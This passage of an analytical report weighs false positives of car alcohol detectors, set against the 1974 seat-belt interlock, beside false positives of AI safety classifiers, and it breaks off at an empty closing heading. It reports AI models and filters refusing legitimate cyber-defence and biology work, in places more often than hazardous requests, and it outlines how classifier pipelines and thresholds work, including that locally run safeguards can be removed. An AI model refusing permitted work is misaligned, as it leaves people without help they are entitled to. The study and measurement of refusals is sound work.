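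*When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020) reports a recollection by Jerry Mashaw, who has studied NHTSA's retreat from rulemaking, that Congress received more letters complaining about the interlock than about President Nixon's "Saturday Night Massacre", the dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor in October 1973. On 27 October 1974 a new law banned the requirement, and NHTSA deleted it from the standard two days later. Carmakers could still install an interlock, as Dyson told a Massachusetts health official the next year, but it no longer counted towards compliance.

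The U.S. Code's *Nonuse of Safety Belts* still bars NHTSA from requiring carmakers to fit an interlock that stops a car from starting or operating when an occupant is unbelted. The 1974 version of the ban also barred NHTSA from accepting interlocks as a way to comply and from requiring a buzzer that ran for more than eight seconds, but Congress dropped those two limits in 2012. The ban covers only seat belts, so it does not prevent NHTSA from requiring an alcohol detector that blocks the engine.

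### What the interlock did to belt use

Researchers counted belts on real roads as well as in rental cars. The Transportation Research Board's review collects the results:

| Cars observed | Drivers wearing any belt | Lap and shoulder belt together |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 models, no reminder | 23% | not given |
| 1972 models, buzzer and light | 25% | not given |
| 1973 models, buzzer and light | 28% | 7% |
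| 1974 models, interlock | 59% | 48% |
| Rental cars, no reminder (1976 study) | not given | 12.8% |
| Rental cars, 4- to 8-second chime that replaced the interlock (1976 study) | not given | 13.1% |

The first four rows come from a 1975 study of 138 sites in six metropolitan areas, and the last two from more than 5,000 observations at Phoenix airport. An NHTSA survey of 19 cities found an even larger jump in belt use, from 28 per cent in 1973 models to 67 per cent in 1974 models. A third of drivers in the 1974 models were still unbelted, although the cars were designed to prevent this. The same share had told the rental-car researchers they would disconnect the device. Belt use then declined as more owners disconnected it.

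The interlock therefore worked, in the sense of saving lives, even while people hated it. IIHS estimates that a lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of fatal injury in a car by 45 per cent. If that held for the belts of 1974, the deaths expected in a group of cars, compared with the same cars with nobody belted, would be:

relative deaths = 1 − 0.45 × share of occupants belted

Raising belt use from 28 to 59 per cent lowers this figure from 0.87 to 0.73, a fall of about 16 per cent. The true effect was probably smaller, since some drivers wore only the lap belt and those who defeated the interlock may well have been the worse drivers.

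The backlash against the botched interlock mandate also set back seat-belt reminders, a useful technology, by decades, and carmakers fear the same for alcohol detectors. The same 1976 study found that the best available reminder would have kept a light on until the driver buckled up, and would have checked that the driver sat down before buckling. By then the law prohibited long buzzers, so NHTSA settled on a chime of four to eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board found no evidence for that length, and the chime made no measurable difference. NHTSA could not require a louder, longer warning until 2012, and it finished a stronger rule only in 2025.

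### Interference or bad engineering

The Transportation Research Board blamed both the device and the way NHTSA introduced it. The interlock was intrusive, and the public mostly did not wear belts, found them uncomfortable and was not convinced that they helped. No state required people to wear them. NHTSA had not run adequate field trials and relied on poor evaluations. A better-tested interlock would presumably have annoyed fewer people, but it is less clear that it would have been kept.

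The later fight over seat belt laws shows that many people objected to interference itself, not just to interlocks whose weight sensors could mistake groceries for a passenger. In the early 1980s, Michigan state representative David Hollister received hate mail comparing him to Hitler when he proposed fining people for not wearing seat belts. At least eight states rejected belt laws on ideological grounds, according to Roos. In a 1978 national survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over policies that force people to change their behaviour, whether through an interlock or a fine.

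That objection did not prevail. New York was the first state to pass a seat belt law, and officials there said that use rose to 70 per cent in less than a year. Every state except New Hampshire now requires adults in the front seat to wear seat belts, and by 2020 more than nine in ten Americans did. Massie and Perry could fairly reply that a driver can still break a belt law, in an emergency or out of stubbornness, and contest the ticket in court, while an interlock takes away that option.

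IIHS later tested whether a gentler lock would work. Researchers recruited 32 people in Maryland who had recently been ticketed for not wearing a belt and admitted they did not always buckle up. In the first week, all of them drove a Chevrolet Cruze with a persistent reminder. In the second week, half of them drove a Cruze with a gearshift interlock. It let the engine start but kept the driver from shifting into gear for 30 seconds unless the people in front had buckled up. The volunteers thought they were comparing trim levels.

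The 16 part-time belt users who tried the interlock were belted for 89 per cent of their travel time in the second week, up from 85 per cent in the first. Among those who kept the reminder, the share fell from 77 per cent to 69. Six of the 16 interlock users got round it at least once, for example by sitting on the belt, waiting out the 30 seconds or unbuckling during the trip. The interlock also blocked another 16 volunteers who said they always wore a belt, all of them at first, because they were used to shifting into gear before buckling.

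About 80 per cent of participants called a gearshift interlock acceptable, and more than 80 per cent favoured the persistent reminder. Only 32 per cent favoured an ignition interlock. The sample was small, and people who borrow a car for a week have less reason to resent its safety devices than people who own one. Nobody in the study drove a car with an ignition interlock, so the 32 per cent reflects what people thought of the idea. Still, the same people judged all three devices, and their support dropped sharply for the one that would keep the engine from starting. This suggests that people most mind a device that gives them no way around it.

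People will tolerate a gearshift interlock that they can bypass, but it saves fewer lives. IIHS estimated that these interlocks would save at least 718 lives a year, and another 358 if drivers could not bypass them, so allowing a bypass gives up about a third of the possible benefit. David Kidd, who led the study, wanted interlocks intrusive enough to get the attention of unbelted drivers without aggravating the great majority who always buckle up.

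That compromise works for seat belts, because a driver who means to comply can do so in two seconds, but it mostly fails for alcohol. A lock that gives way after 30 seconds would hardly stop a drunk driver, and a sober driver whom the detector has misjudged has no equivalent way to comply. The columnist Lauren Fix (2026), in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, centres her case against the mandate on stranded sober drivers. The history of the seat belt interlock favours opponents on this point more than supporters usually admit, because an alcohol detector has to be at least as strict as the interlock that Congress banned, and wrong much less often.

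Supporters have a better answer on principle. The 1974 interlock overruled people for their own good, since a seat belt mainly protects the person wearing it, but a drunk driver endangers everyone else on the road. Even the ACLU and its allies accepted that governments are justified in regulating cars heavily, because what people do in them can have grave consequences for others. A person can therefore defend the right to go unbelted without defending a right to drive drunk. The argument justifies stopping drunk drivers but does not by itself justify testing sober ones, so the privacy protections still matter.

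### When the company does hold the switch

Most AI services run on a company's computers, so the company receives every request and can cut off a user remotely at any moment. A safety classifier also cannot screen a request without processing its contents. Remote shutoff and the transfer of user data have been wrongly attributed to Section 24220, but they are already part of how most AI services work. No law requires this arrangement, though a safeguard mandate could give companies more reason to use it. Whether anyone else, such as a government, may order a shutdown is a separate legal question.

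Applied to AI, the remedy that the civil liberties groups proposed for cars would mean running the model and its safeguards on the user's own machine, so that no data leaves it. This protects privacy very well, but a user who controls the machine can usually also remove the safeguards, much as drivers in 1974 disconnected the interlock. Lawmakers who want safeguards that users cannot remove therefore have reason to favour models that companies host and monitor. For hosted models, the groups' other principle, storing little data and deleting it soon, is the more practical way to protect privacy. However, a company that keeps no record of requests will find it harder to spot someone who spreads a dangerous project over many innocent-looking questions.

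The difference between the gearshift lock and the ignition lock also has a rough counterpart in AI services. A service that passes a suspicious question to a less capable model still gives the user some answer, while one that closes the account gives none. If the IIHS volunteers are any guide, people will accept the milder response much more readily, even when it inconveniences them. A user whom an AI service wrongly refuses can also often find the same information elsewhere, but a driver stranded at night has no such alternative. The autonomy objection is therefore weaker against most AI refusals than against a car that will not start. It grows stronger as people depend more on one AI system for their work or health, because a mistaken cut-off then does more harm than a withheld answer.

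## How many sober drivers an alcohol detector would stop

How often an alcohol detector would wrongly stop someone depends mostly on how many sober trips there are. NHTSA works from 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States. It also cites an estimate by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, the base rate (the share of trips that are truly dangerous before anyone applies a test) is:

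127 million ÷ 227 billion = 0.056 per cent, or about one trip in 1,800

Suppose every car had a detector that was right 99.9 per cent of the time, about impaired and unimpaired drivers alike. In a year it would do this:

| | Trips | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired drivers | 127 million | 126.9 million | 0.1 million |
| Everyone else | 226,873 million | 226.9 million | 226,646 million |

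Share of stops that are correct = 126.9 ÷ (126.9 + 226.9) = 36 per cent

An alcohol detector that wrongly stops one unimpaired trip in 1,000 would make nearly two false stops for every drunk trip, because unimpaired trips outnumber impaired ones by about 1,800 to one. Almost two in three of the drivers it stopped would be fit to drive. Across the country's roughly 235 million licensed drivers, false stops would average about one per driver per year.

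NHTSA estimates that a 99.9 per cent accurate detector would make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, far below 227 million. The agency does not show its working. One guess is that it had the early years of the mandate in mind. If new cars replace about a twentieth of the fleet each year, there would be about 11 million false stops in the first year and 45 million in the fourth, which fits NHTSA's range. Even then, the annual total would pass 100 million in the ninth year.

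The same sum also works backwards. To keep false stops to one million a year with a detector in every car, the error rate on unimpaired trips could be no higher than:

1 million ÷ 226,873 million = 0.00044 per cent

The detector would have to be right about 99.9996 per cent of the time, and even then it would wrongly stop one driver in 235 each year.

The number of drunk trips is much less certain than the total number of trips. The CDC's figure comes from a survey, and some people who drove drunk will not admit it or do not know it. Allen, Campbell and colleagues, in *Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS)*, combined a roadside survey of drivers from 2013 and 2014 with national travel data and estimated that 0.55 per cent of trips involve a driver over 0.08, about ten times the share NHTSA's inputs give. At that rate, 85 per cent of the 99.9 per cent detector's stops would be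 correct instead of 36 per cent. But the detector would still wrongly stop about 226 million drivers, almost as many as with NHTSA's inputs.

### Most errors fall just below the limit

An alcohol sensor's readings scatter around the true value, so the drivers who fail because of random error are mostly those whose true value is close to the limit. Applying a single accuracy figure to every driver wrongly implies that a teetotaller is as likely to fail the test as a driver at 0.079.

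Allen and colleagues, who work on the DADSS programme, illustrate this with an example sensor that wrongly stops one driver in ten at a true level of 0.07. Multiplying their error rates by NHTSA's 227 billion trips gives:

| Driver's true alcohol level | Share of trips | Chance of a false stop | False stops a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 97.89% | under 1 in 10 million | under 22,000 |
| 0.001 to 0.049 | 1.25% | 1 in 10,000 | about 280,000 |
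| 0.05 to 0.079 | 0.31% | 1 in 10 | about 70 million |

NHTSA counts a stop as a false positive if the driver is anywhere below the legal limit, and by that definition this sensor makes about 70 million errors a year. Fewer than 22,000 of them would involve someone who had drunk nothing. Most of the rest would be drivers whom Utah already treats as over the limit. (The 70 million is itself on the high side, because Allen and colleagues apply the error rate for 0.07 to the whole band down to 0.05.)

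I would not lean too hard on the 22,000, though.

The calculation covers only random scatter, not broken sensors or alcohol that reaches the sensor from sources other than the driver's blood. Allen and colleagues say that field results have matched the model's predictions.

### What the DADSS programme is aiming for

Biondo, Zaouk and Sundararajan, in *Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS)*, explain how the programme arrived at its accuracy target. They started from the requirements for the breath testers that police use for evidence, which allow a consistent offset of 0.005 and a random scatter (standard deviation) of 0.0042. They wanted a margin of six standard deviations, the car industry's usual benchmark:

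0.005 + 6 × 0.0042 = 0.030

A police-grade device could therefore read a true 0.08 as anything from 0.05 to 0.11. To catch everyone at 0.08, a carmaker would have to set the trigger at 0.05, and the device would then stop some people at 0.02. Biondo and colleagues concluded that both kinds of error had to shrink to 0.0003 at the limit, less than a tenth of what police testers are allowed. The trigger could then be set at about 0.078, and nobody below about 0.075 would face a retest.

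The programme's engineers set a reliability benchmark of 3.4 failures per million uses, which would mean about 770,000 failures a year over 227 billion trips. This is close to the one-million ceiling worked out above, so the benchmark seems about right.

They also want an answer within 325 milliseconds, about as long as a car already takes to get ready to move. Existing breath testers can take 30 seconds or more. A 30-second wait on every trip would take about 1.9 billion hours a year from American drivers, nearly all of it from people who had done nothing wrong.

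### What the sensors have achieved

The best published result for a DADSS sensor comes from human tests of the third-generation breath device. Allen and colleagues weighted the results to match American drivers and found that the device caught 91.6 per cent of those over the limit and cleared 99.93 per cent of those under it. If fitted to every car, it would miss one drunk driver in 12 and wrongly stop about 159 million trips a year. Between 42 and 88 per cent of its stops would be correct, depending on whether the CDC's or the roadside survey's estimate of drunk trips is closer to the truth.

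NHTSA told Congress in February 2026 that it knew of no technology claiming to come close to 99.9 per cent accuracy with both sober and drunk drivers. The sensor that reached 99.93 per cent with sober drivers falls well short of 99.9 per cent with drunk ones. It also needed drivers to direct a breath at it, which the mandate rules out, and its developers measured its accuracy themselves.

*Development of the DADSS Breath Alcohol Sensor System for Automobiles* reports the programme's laboratory work in more detail. Between 2015 and 2023, 70 volunteers drank measured doses of alcohol and breathed towards the sensors while a catheter drew their blood. The researchers compared 9,163 breath readings with blood samples taken within three minutes and found a correlation of 0.89. The sensors read high. By the study's equation, a raw reading of 0.080 corresponded to an average blood level of about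 0.074. The researchers corrected for this, and a manufacturer could too.

A correlation across the whole range from zero to 0.22 does not show how often a sensor puts a driver on the wrong side of 0.08. Only 7 per cent of the readings came from the newest sensor tested. The volunteers' average age was 29, and the study excluded people with any of a long list of illnesses. The exclusions made it safe to give the volunteers alcohol, but they left out many of the drivers most likely to cause a wrong reading. The device took "a matter of seconds" to give a result, which is still slower than the target.

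### Errors that a second test will not fix

Mouthwash, or a last sip before leaving, leaves alcohol in the mouth, which took 15 to 20 minutes to clear in volunteers. NHTSA's 2024 notice also asked about vaping, hand sanitiser and clothes soaked in alcohol. The DADSS specification requires breath sensors to work despite perfume, tobacco smoke and the ketones that some diseases add to the breath.

Passengers may be the most awkward source of error. The DADSS sensor targets the driver's breath, but if a design drew in an even mix of everyone's, a sober driver taking home three friends at 0.12 would register 0.09, and the car would not move. The carbon dioxide correction would not help, because the friends exhale carbon dioxide too.

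A medical condition concentrates errors on the same people. Even if false stops averaged only one per driver per year, a driver whose breath carries ketones every morning might fail the test every morning. Cameras have a similar problem. NHTSA asked whether involuntary eye movements and twitching eyelids, which can accompany drinking, might also occur in older or stressed drivers, and how the technology would treat people with facial differences.

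Allen and colleagues propose two ways to reduce false stops. The simpler is to raise the trigger. For their example sensor, the trade looks like this, with the last column scaled to 227 billion trips:

| Trigger | Drunk drivers stopped | Deaths prevented a year | False stops per million trips | False stops a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 99.98% | 11,998 | 2,134 | about 480 million |
| 0.08 | 96% | 11,520 | 300 | about 70 million |
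| 0.10 | 71% | 8,520 | 5 | about 1 million |

A trigger of 0.10 would cut false stops to about a million, even with this fairly crude sensor. It would probably lose fewer than the 3,000 lives in the table. Allen and colleagues assume that missing 29 per cent of drunk drivers means missing 29 per cent of the deaths, but the drivers it misses are mainly those between 0.08 and 0.10, and most drunk drivers in fatal crashes are above 0.10.

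They also propose testing again and stopping only drivers who fail both tests. They multiply the measured sensor's false-positive rate by itself and calculate that false stops would fall from 700 per million trips to 0.5. That is much too optimistic, because only drivers who failed the first test take the second, and nearly all of them are close to the limit, where the example sensor fails one in ten. If one in ten fail again, there would be about 70 false stops per million trips, or some 16 million a year. By the same reasoning, a retest would let fewer drunk drivers go than they calculate, since someone at 0.20 will fail every time.

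A retest with the same sensor also repeats any error that comes from a passenger or an illness. A different kind of sensor would be a better check. A touch sensor, for example, isn't affected by passengers' breath. But DADSS suspended work on its touch sensor in April 2025 after funding delays, so it could finish the breath sensor.

### Cameras and driving behaviour

NHTSA has also suggested using a camera as the second check. An alcohol sensor set to a very low threshold would activate the system, and the driver's eyes and steering would then have to show signs of impairment too. This requires a camera system that can recognise drunkenness. *Assessment of Driver Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment Detection* (Prendez, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the review of 331 technologies behind NHTSA's reports, found three camera systems whose makers claimed to be working on detecting alcohol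 impairment, but too little clinical evidence that a camera alone could do it. The review relied on public descriptions, did not test any product, and covers technology only up to October 2022, so newer systems may be better.

Driving behaviour is an even poorer guide to whether a driver is drunk. In *NHTSA's DrIIVE Program*, a reissue of a 2022 report, Brown, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) trained algorithms on data from a driving simulator. They scored each one by the chance that it would rate a random impaired stretch of driving as more suspicious than a random unimpaired one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The intoxication algorithm scored 0.50, which rose to 0.78 once the researchers adjusted the data for each driver's normal driving. A system in a real car would have to estimate its owner's normal driving from data that doesn't record whether the owner was sober.

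The algorithm also mistook tiredness for drunkenness. One version, which took the driver's recent history into account, wrongly classified 89 per cent of the data from a drowsiness study as drunk driving. Drowsy drivers are dangerous too, so the error was partly about the cause. An earlier simulator study for NHTSA did better, separating drivers above and below 0.08 with 73 to 86 per cent accuracy after about eight minutes at the wheel. The agency compared that accuracy with that of a roadside sobriety test, which police give to people they already suspect. If the system checked every trip, even 86 per cent accuracy would mean about 32 billion false alarms a year.

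### What each mistake costs

The sensor cannot tell a true positive from a false one, so the car has to treat both drivers the same way. How many errors are tolerable therefore depends on what the car does next. Allen and colleagues set it out as a subtraction:

net value = (value of stopping a drunk driver × drunk drivers stopped) − (harm of a false stop × false stops)

They leave the values to policymakers. NHTSA puts the full cost to society of one road death at about $14.1 million. Take the 99.9 per cent detector in every car, and Farmer's upper limit of 9,409 lives a year. Suppose also that one drunk driver in ten obeys a warning light, that limiting the car's speed prevents half the deaths, and that refusing to start prevents all of them. The costs per false alarm below are assumptions too, meant to cover annoyance, lost time and a taxi:

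| Countermeasure | Lives saved a year | Value | Assumed cost of a false alarm | Total cost of false alarms | Break-even cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning light | 940 | $13 billion | $1 | $0.2 billion | $58 |
| Speed limit | 4,700 | $66 billion | $50 | $11 billion | $290 |
| Refusal to start | 9,400 | $133 billion | $100 | $23 billion | $580 |

The last column is the most useful because it does not depend on the assumed costs. A car that refuses to start does more good than harm if the average false refusal costs less than about $580. Most would cost far less, though one in an emergency could cost far more.

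The table leaves out stopping in traffic because a mistaken stop there can kill. The detector would make about 354 million stops a year. That includes correct stops, because a drunk driver parked in a live lane is in danger too. If one in 38,000 of those stops led to a death, the system would kill as many people as it saved. Limiting a car's speed on a motorway carries some of the same risk. Even correctly refusing to start a car can be dangerous, and NHTSA worries about drunk people who walk home in the road or spend the night stranded.

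By this arithmetic, preventing the car from starting is the best option even if the detector wrongly stops every driver about once a year. The public is unlikely to accept that. Congress abolished the 1974 interlock even though it worked, and a detector mandate would stop saving lives if it were repealed too. Heavy drinkers also have the most reason to disable the device. People would therefore probably demand a much more accurate detector than the arithmetic requires.

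According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Seeing Machines, which makes driver-monitoring cameras, proposed that regulators first require cars to detect distraction and drowsiness, then alcohol, and only after that require interventions. That order would suit a company that already sells the cameras, but it would also delay harsher responses until the sensors are more mature.

A carmaker could also have the car warn the driver from a reading of 0.08 and refuse to start only from 0.15. The example sensor's readings have a standard deviation of roughly 0.008, so locking out a driver just under the limit would take an error of about nine standard deviations, which would practically never happen by chance. Much of the benefit would remain, because most drunk-driving deaths involve a driver at 0.15 or above. The remaining false lockouts would come from mouthwash, passengers, illness and faulty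 parts, and nobody knows how common those are in everyday driving.

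## How often AI safeguards block legitimate requests

Evidence of false alarms from passive alcohol detectors so far comes only from calculations and laboratory results, but safety classifiers already screen live requests to AI models. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a model whose classifiers it knew would block a large number of harmless questions.

### Why Claude Fable 5 launched with a blunt filter

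Claude Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June. When its classifiers flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said in its launch post that it had set up this fallback for most requests about biology and chemistry.

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic decided that this was no longer enough because the new model could do real research. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's safety report for the release, describes an exercise in which six teams planned how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for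 novel biological weapons, but said the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the false positives by comparing the possible harms. Misuse in biology could be catastrophic, while a harmless question flagged by mistake would only get a weaker model's answer. Holding the model back until the classifier improved would have made everyone wait weeks or months.

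The risk of a catastrophe justifies a strict filter, but it would equally justify delaying the model's release. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that it chose an imprecise filter over a delay because it wanted to launch quickly.

### How the classifier decides

Such a classifier is built from a written list of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, for what to allow and what to block. Developers use the rules to produce examples of allowed and blocked text, then train a small model on them. Fable 5's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger one, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

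*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on an earlier and narrower Anthropic system, shows how a developer can choose the threshold at which a classifier triggers. The researchers tried many combinations of settings and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on extra refusals, such as half a percentage point on ordinary multi-turn conversations. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations.

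Newer designs check requests in two stages. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the cybersecurity filter on Claude Opus 5 starts with a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity on every request. If the probe flags anything, a second model judges the request and the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains that the first detector can use little compute and be oversensitive because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. If the first stage flagged 5 per cent of harmless requests and the second cleared 98 per cent of those, for example, only 0.1 per cent of harmless requests would be refused.

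Unlike a repeat breath test with the same sensor, a second, different classifier should avoid some of the first one's mistakes, but both may still make errors on the same alarming subjects.

### What the 85 per cent figure measures

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards fired in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That average includes programmers and office workers who never mention biology. The rate must have been far higher for somebody revising for a biology exam, since Anthropic later wrote that it had launched with "almost all biology queries blocked".

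By 7 August, about eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic had rewritten the rules with advice from inside and outside experts, built new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent in its own testing. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology or drug design still mostly go to a weaker model, now Opus 5.

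The 85 per cent cut reported in August covers all biology fallbacks, including correct ones, so it is not quite a cut in false positives. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, gives the same figure for only harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August version is right, at least 85 per cent of what the launch filter stopped in that testing was material Anthropic now thinks safe enough to answer.

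Outsiders cannot tell whether the new filter misses more dangerous requests than the old one. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could help or harm, but it gives no miss rate for either version. Only raising the threshold on the old classifier would almost certainly have increased misses. Retraining can reduce both missed dangerous requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones, because a classifier that separates the two more sharply needs less of a safety margin. Anthropic's claim to have achieved this is plausible, but its published evidence covers only the wrongly blocked requests.

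The filter still stopped many biology tasks in an outside test in September. LatchBio, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in biology, put Fable 5.1 through 10,552 runs on the day of its release. The model answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one drug-research benchmark. On another benchmark, it refused 16.8 per cent of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code and 49.3 per cent in a different harness, the software that lets a model use tools. It refused some work with no obvious danger, such as interpreting how genetic variants affect a patient's response to a drug, but never refused tasks on zebrafish, mice and other model organisms.

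Most of this blocking is policy, since Anthropic openly sends professional life-science research to its Opus models. The effect also varies widely with the kind of science. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that November's Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent on a general test of scientific research, against 75.3 per cent for the same model with looser safeguards.

### How many people complained

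There seems to be no public count of complaints about Fable 5. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

A filter in Fable 5 at first limited help with building rival AI models without telling the user. Anthropic later apologized and made those limits visible, telling Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". A spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while the company adjusted its classifiers to new threats.

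Biologists were unhappy with AI models before Fable 5. In May 2026, Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer at American Wetware, described daily "frustration" with leading models, according to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. Boyle helped write that benchmark and had an interest in showing that refusals are a problem, so the measurements are better evidence than his complaint.

### Cyber defenders refused during a contest

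In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, so every refusal was a false positive. The three models in the study refused 291 of the requests (12.2 per cent). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o refused 10.2 per cent and the open model Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 per cent.

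Refusal rates were highest for some of the most urgent work. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests about hardening a system, which means closing its weak points before an attacker finds them, and 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malicious software. They refused no requests about reading system logs.

Models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing security terms such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the 11.2 per cent rate for other requests. Given the overall refusal rate of 12.2 per cent, only about one request in 20 can have contained such a term, so roughly seven in eight refusals fell on requests with none. Campbell and colleagues nevertheless call vocabulary the dominant predictor. Their attempt to predict refusals from the keywords and any claim of authorisation scored 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing, while predictions from a numerical summary of the whole request's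 meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have reacted to requests whose subject resembled an attack, whatever words the student chose.

The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned permission, for example by saying "I'm on the blue team", and 11.6 per cent of the others, perhaps because attackers make the same claims. Because the models cannot verify such claims, they are a poor substitute for vetting users beforehand.

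The study's software counted vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals, so the 12.2 per cent includes some responses that were not outright refusals. Campbell's (2026) blog post on the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the whole figure as outright refusals, which does not match the paper. The models date from 2024, and since no attackers took part, the data cannot show how many attacks the refusals would have prevented.

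### Biology tests that measure both errors

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard. One routine task asked for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as in work on antivenom. Across 16 combinations of model and harness, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

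On this test, the filters do worse than no filter, because a refusal makes it *less* likely that the task was dangerous, as if an alcohol detector stopped sober drivers more often than drunk ones. But the result depends heavily on the test's design. Wintermute and colleagues filled the routine tasks with alarming terms and kept such terms out of the hazardous ones, so they tested the cases where a filter that reacts to surface wording does worst. They also say that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe". The result shows that these filters respond largely to how a request looks, but it doesn't measure how often they make mistakes on everyday requests.

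Most of the refusals came from the companies' separate filters, before the model had reasoned about the task. OpenAI's filter stopped GPT-5.5 on 40 per cent of routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4 per cent. In a second experiment, the researchers asked the agents to judge whether each task was safe. When the filter did not stop them from reasoning, GPT-5.5 and Grok spotted slightly more of the hazards, up to 19.6 per cent compared with 13 per cent. The sample was small, and the agents still missed at least about four in five hazards.

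Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) asked simpler questions in *BioTIER* and found a lower rate of false positives. Experts at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and their colleagues wrote 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. They ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the dangerous prompts, 96.4 per cent, but it also refused the largest share of the harmless ones, 23.7 per cent.

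| Study | Legitimate requests refused | Dangerous requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues, 3 models | 7% to 20% | not tested |
| Wintermute and colleagues, 16 combinations | 7% to 74% | 1% to 62% |
| Marshall and colleagues, 52 models | 0% to 24% | 6% to 96% |

The two biology studies differ mainly in whose requests they imitate. Many of BioTIER's harmless prompts are short, conceptual questions that a student might ask. BioSecBench-Refusal uses tasks that a working biologist would do with data files and software. A general false-positive rate for biology therefore means little unless readers know whose requests it covers.

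Even within BioTIER, the wrongly refused prompts clustered in areas close to the dangerous subjects, such as virology and biosafety. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that the trade-off between refusing harmless prompts and answering dangerous ones exists but is limited. The best evidence is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 45.5 per cent of the dangerous prompts in May and 73.5 per cent on 2 July, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.

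A high refusal rate is thus a poor measure of safety by itself. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, used a measure called Youden's J, which in this setting comes to:

J = share of risky requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

One test used 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. It scored 19 models on J, which measures how well a model tells the categories of request apart. A model that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, though it ranked only seventh for how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65 per cent lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at spotting the risky requests. Even the risky requests were legitimate research on regulated organisms and toxins, so J does not measure whether a model stops criminals.

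### A worked example with invented numbers

The base-rate arithmetic for detecting drunk drivers also applies to AI filters, but nobody outside the companies knows how rare dangerous requests are. All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose a service receives 10 million biology requests a day, of which 100, or one in 100,000, are dangerous. The three filters below wrongly block 90 per cent, 13.5 per cent and 0.1 per cent of the harmless requests. The second filter produces 85 per cent fewer false positives than the first.

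| Filter | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very broad | 99 of 100 | 9.0 million | 1 in 91,000 |
| Retuned | 95 of 100 | 1.35 million | 1 in 14,000 |
| Precise | 90 of 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 112 |

Even the precise filter, which allows 99.9 per cent of harmless requests, blocks 111 harmless requests for every dangerous one it blocks. With NHTSA's inputs, a car detector of the same quality would be right in 36 per cent of its stops, because drunk trips are much more common than dangerous biology requests are in this example. Almost any filter for a rare danger would fail if judged by the share of its blocks that are correct.

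The cost of each error is a better guide. Suppose a wrongly blocked user loses ten cents' worth of value by getting a weaker answer. Moving from the very broad filter to the retuned one spares about 7.65 million users a day, worth $765,000, and lets four more dangerous requests through:

tolerable harm per extra missed request = $765,000 ÷ 4 = about $191,000

An attack that killed a million people would cost $14.1 trillion at NHTSA's value of $14.1 million per death. The benefits of retuning would exceed its costs only if fewer than one in 74 million missed requests led to such an attack. At four extra misses a day, that rate would mean about one attack every 50,000 years.

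Anthropic's reasoning is hard to dismiss or confirm. A tiny chance of a huge loss can outweigh millions of small annoyances, but whether it does here depends on a probability that nobody can measure and on the four extra misses. If retraining let no more dangerous requests through, the August change was simply an improvement, so the missing figure for the miss rate is the most important number in the episode.

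### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

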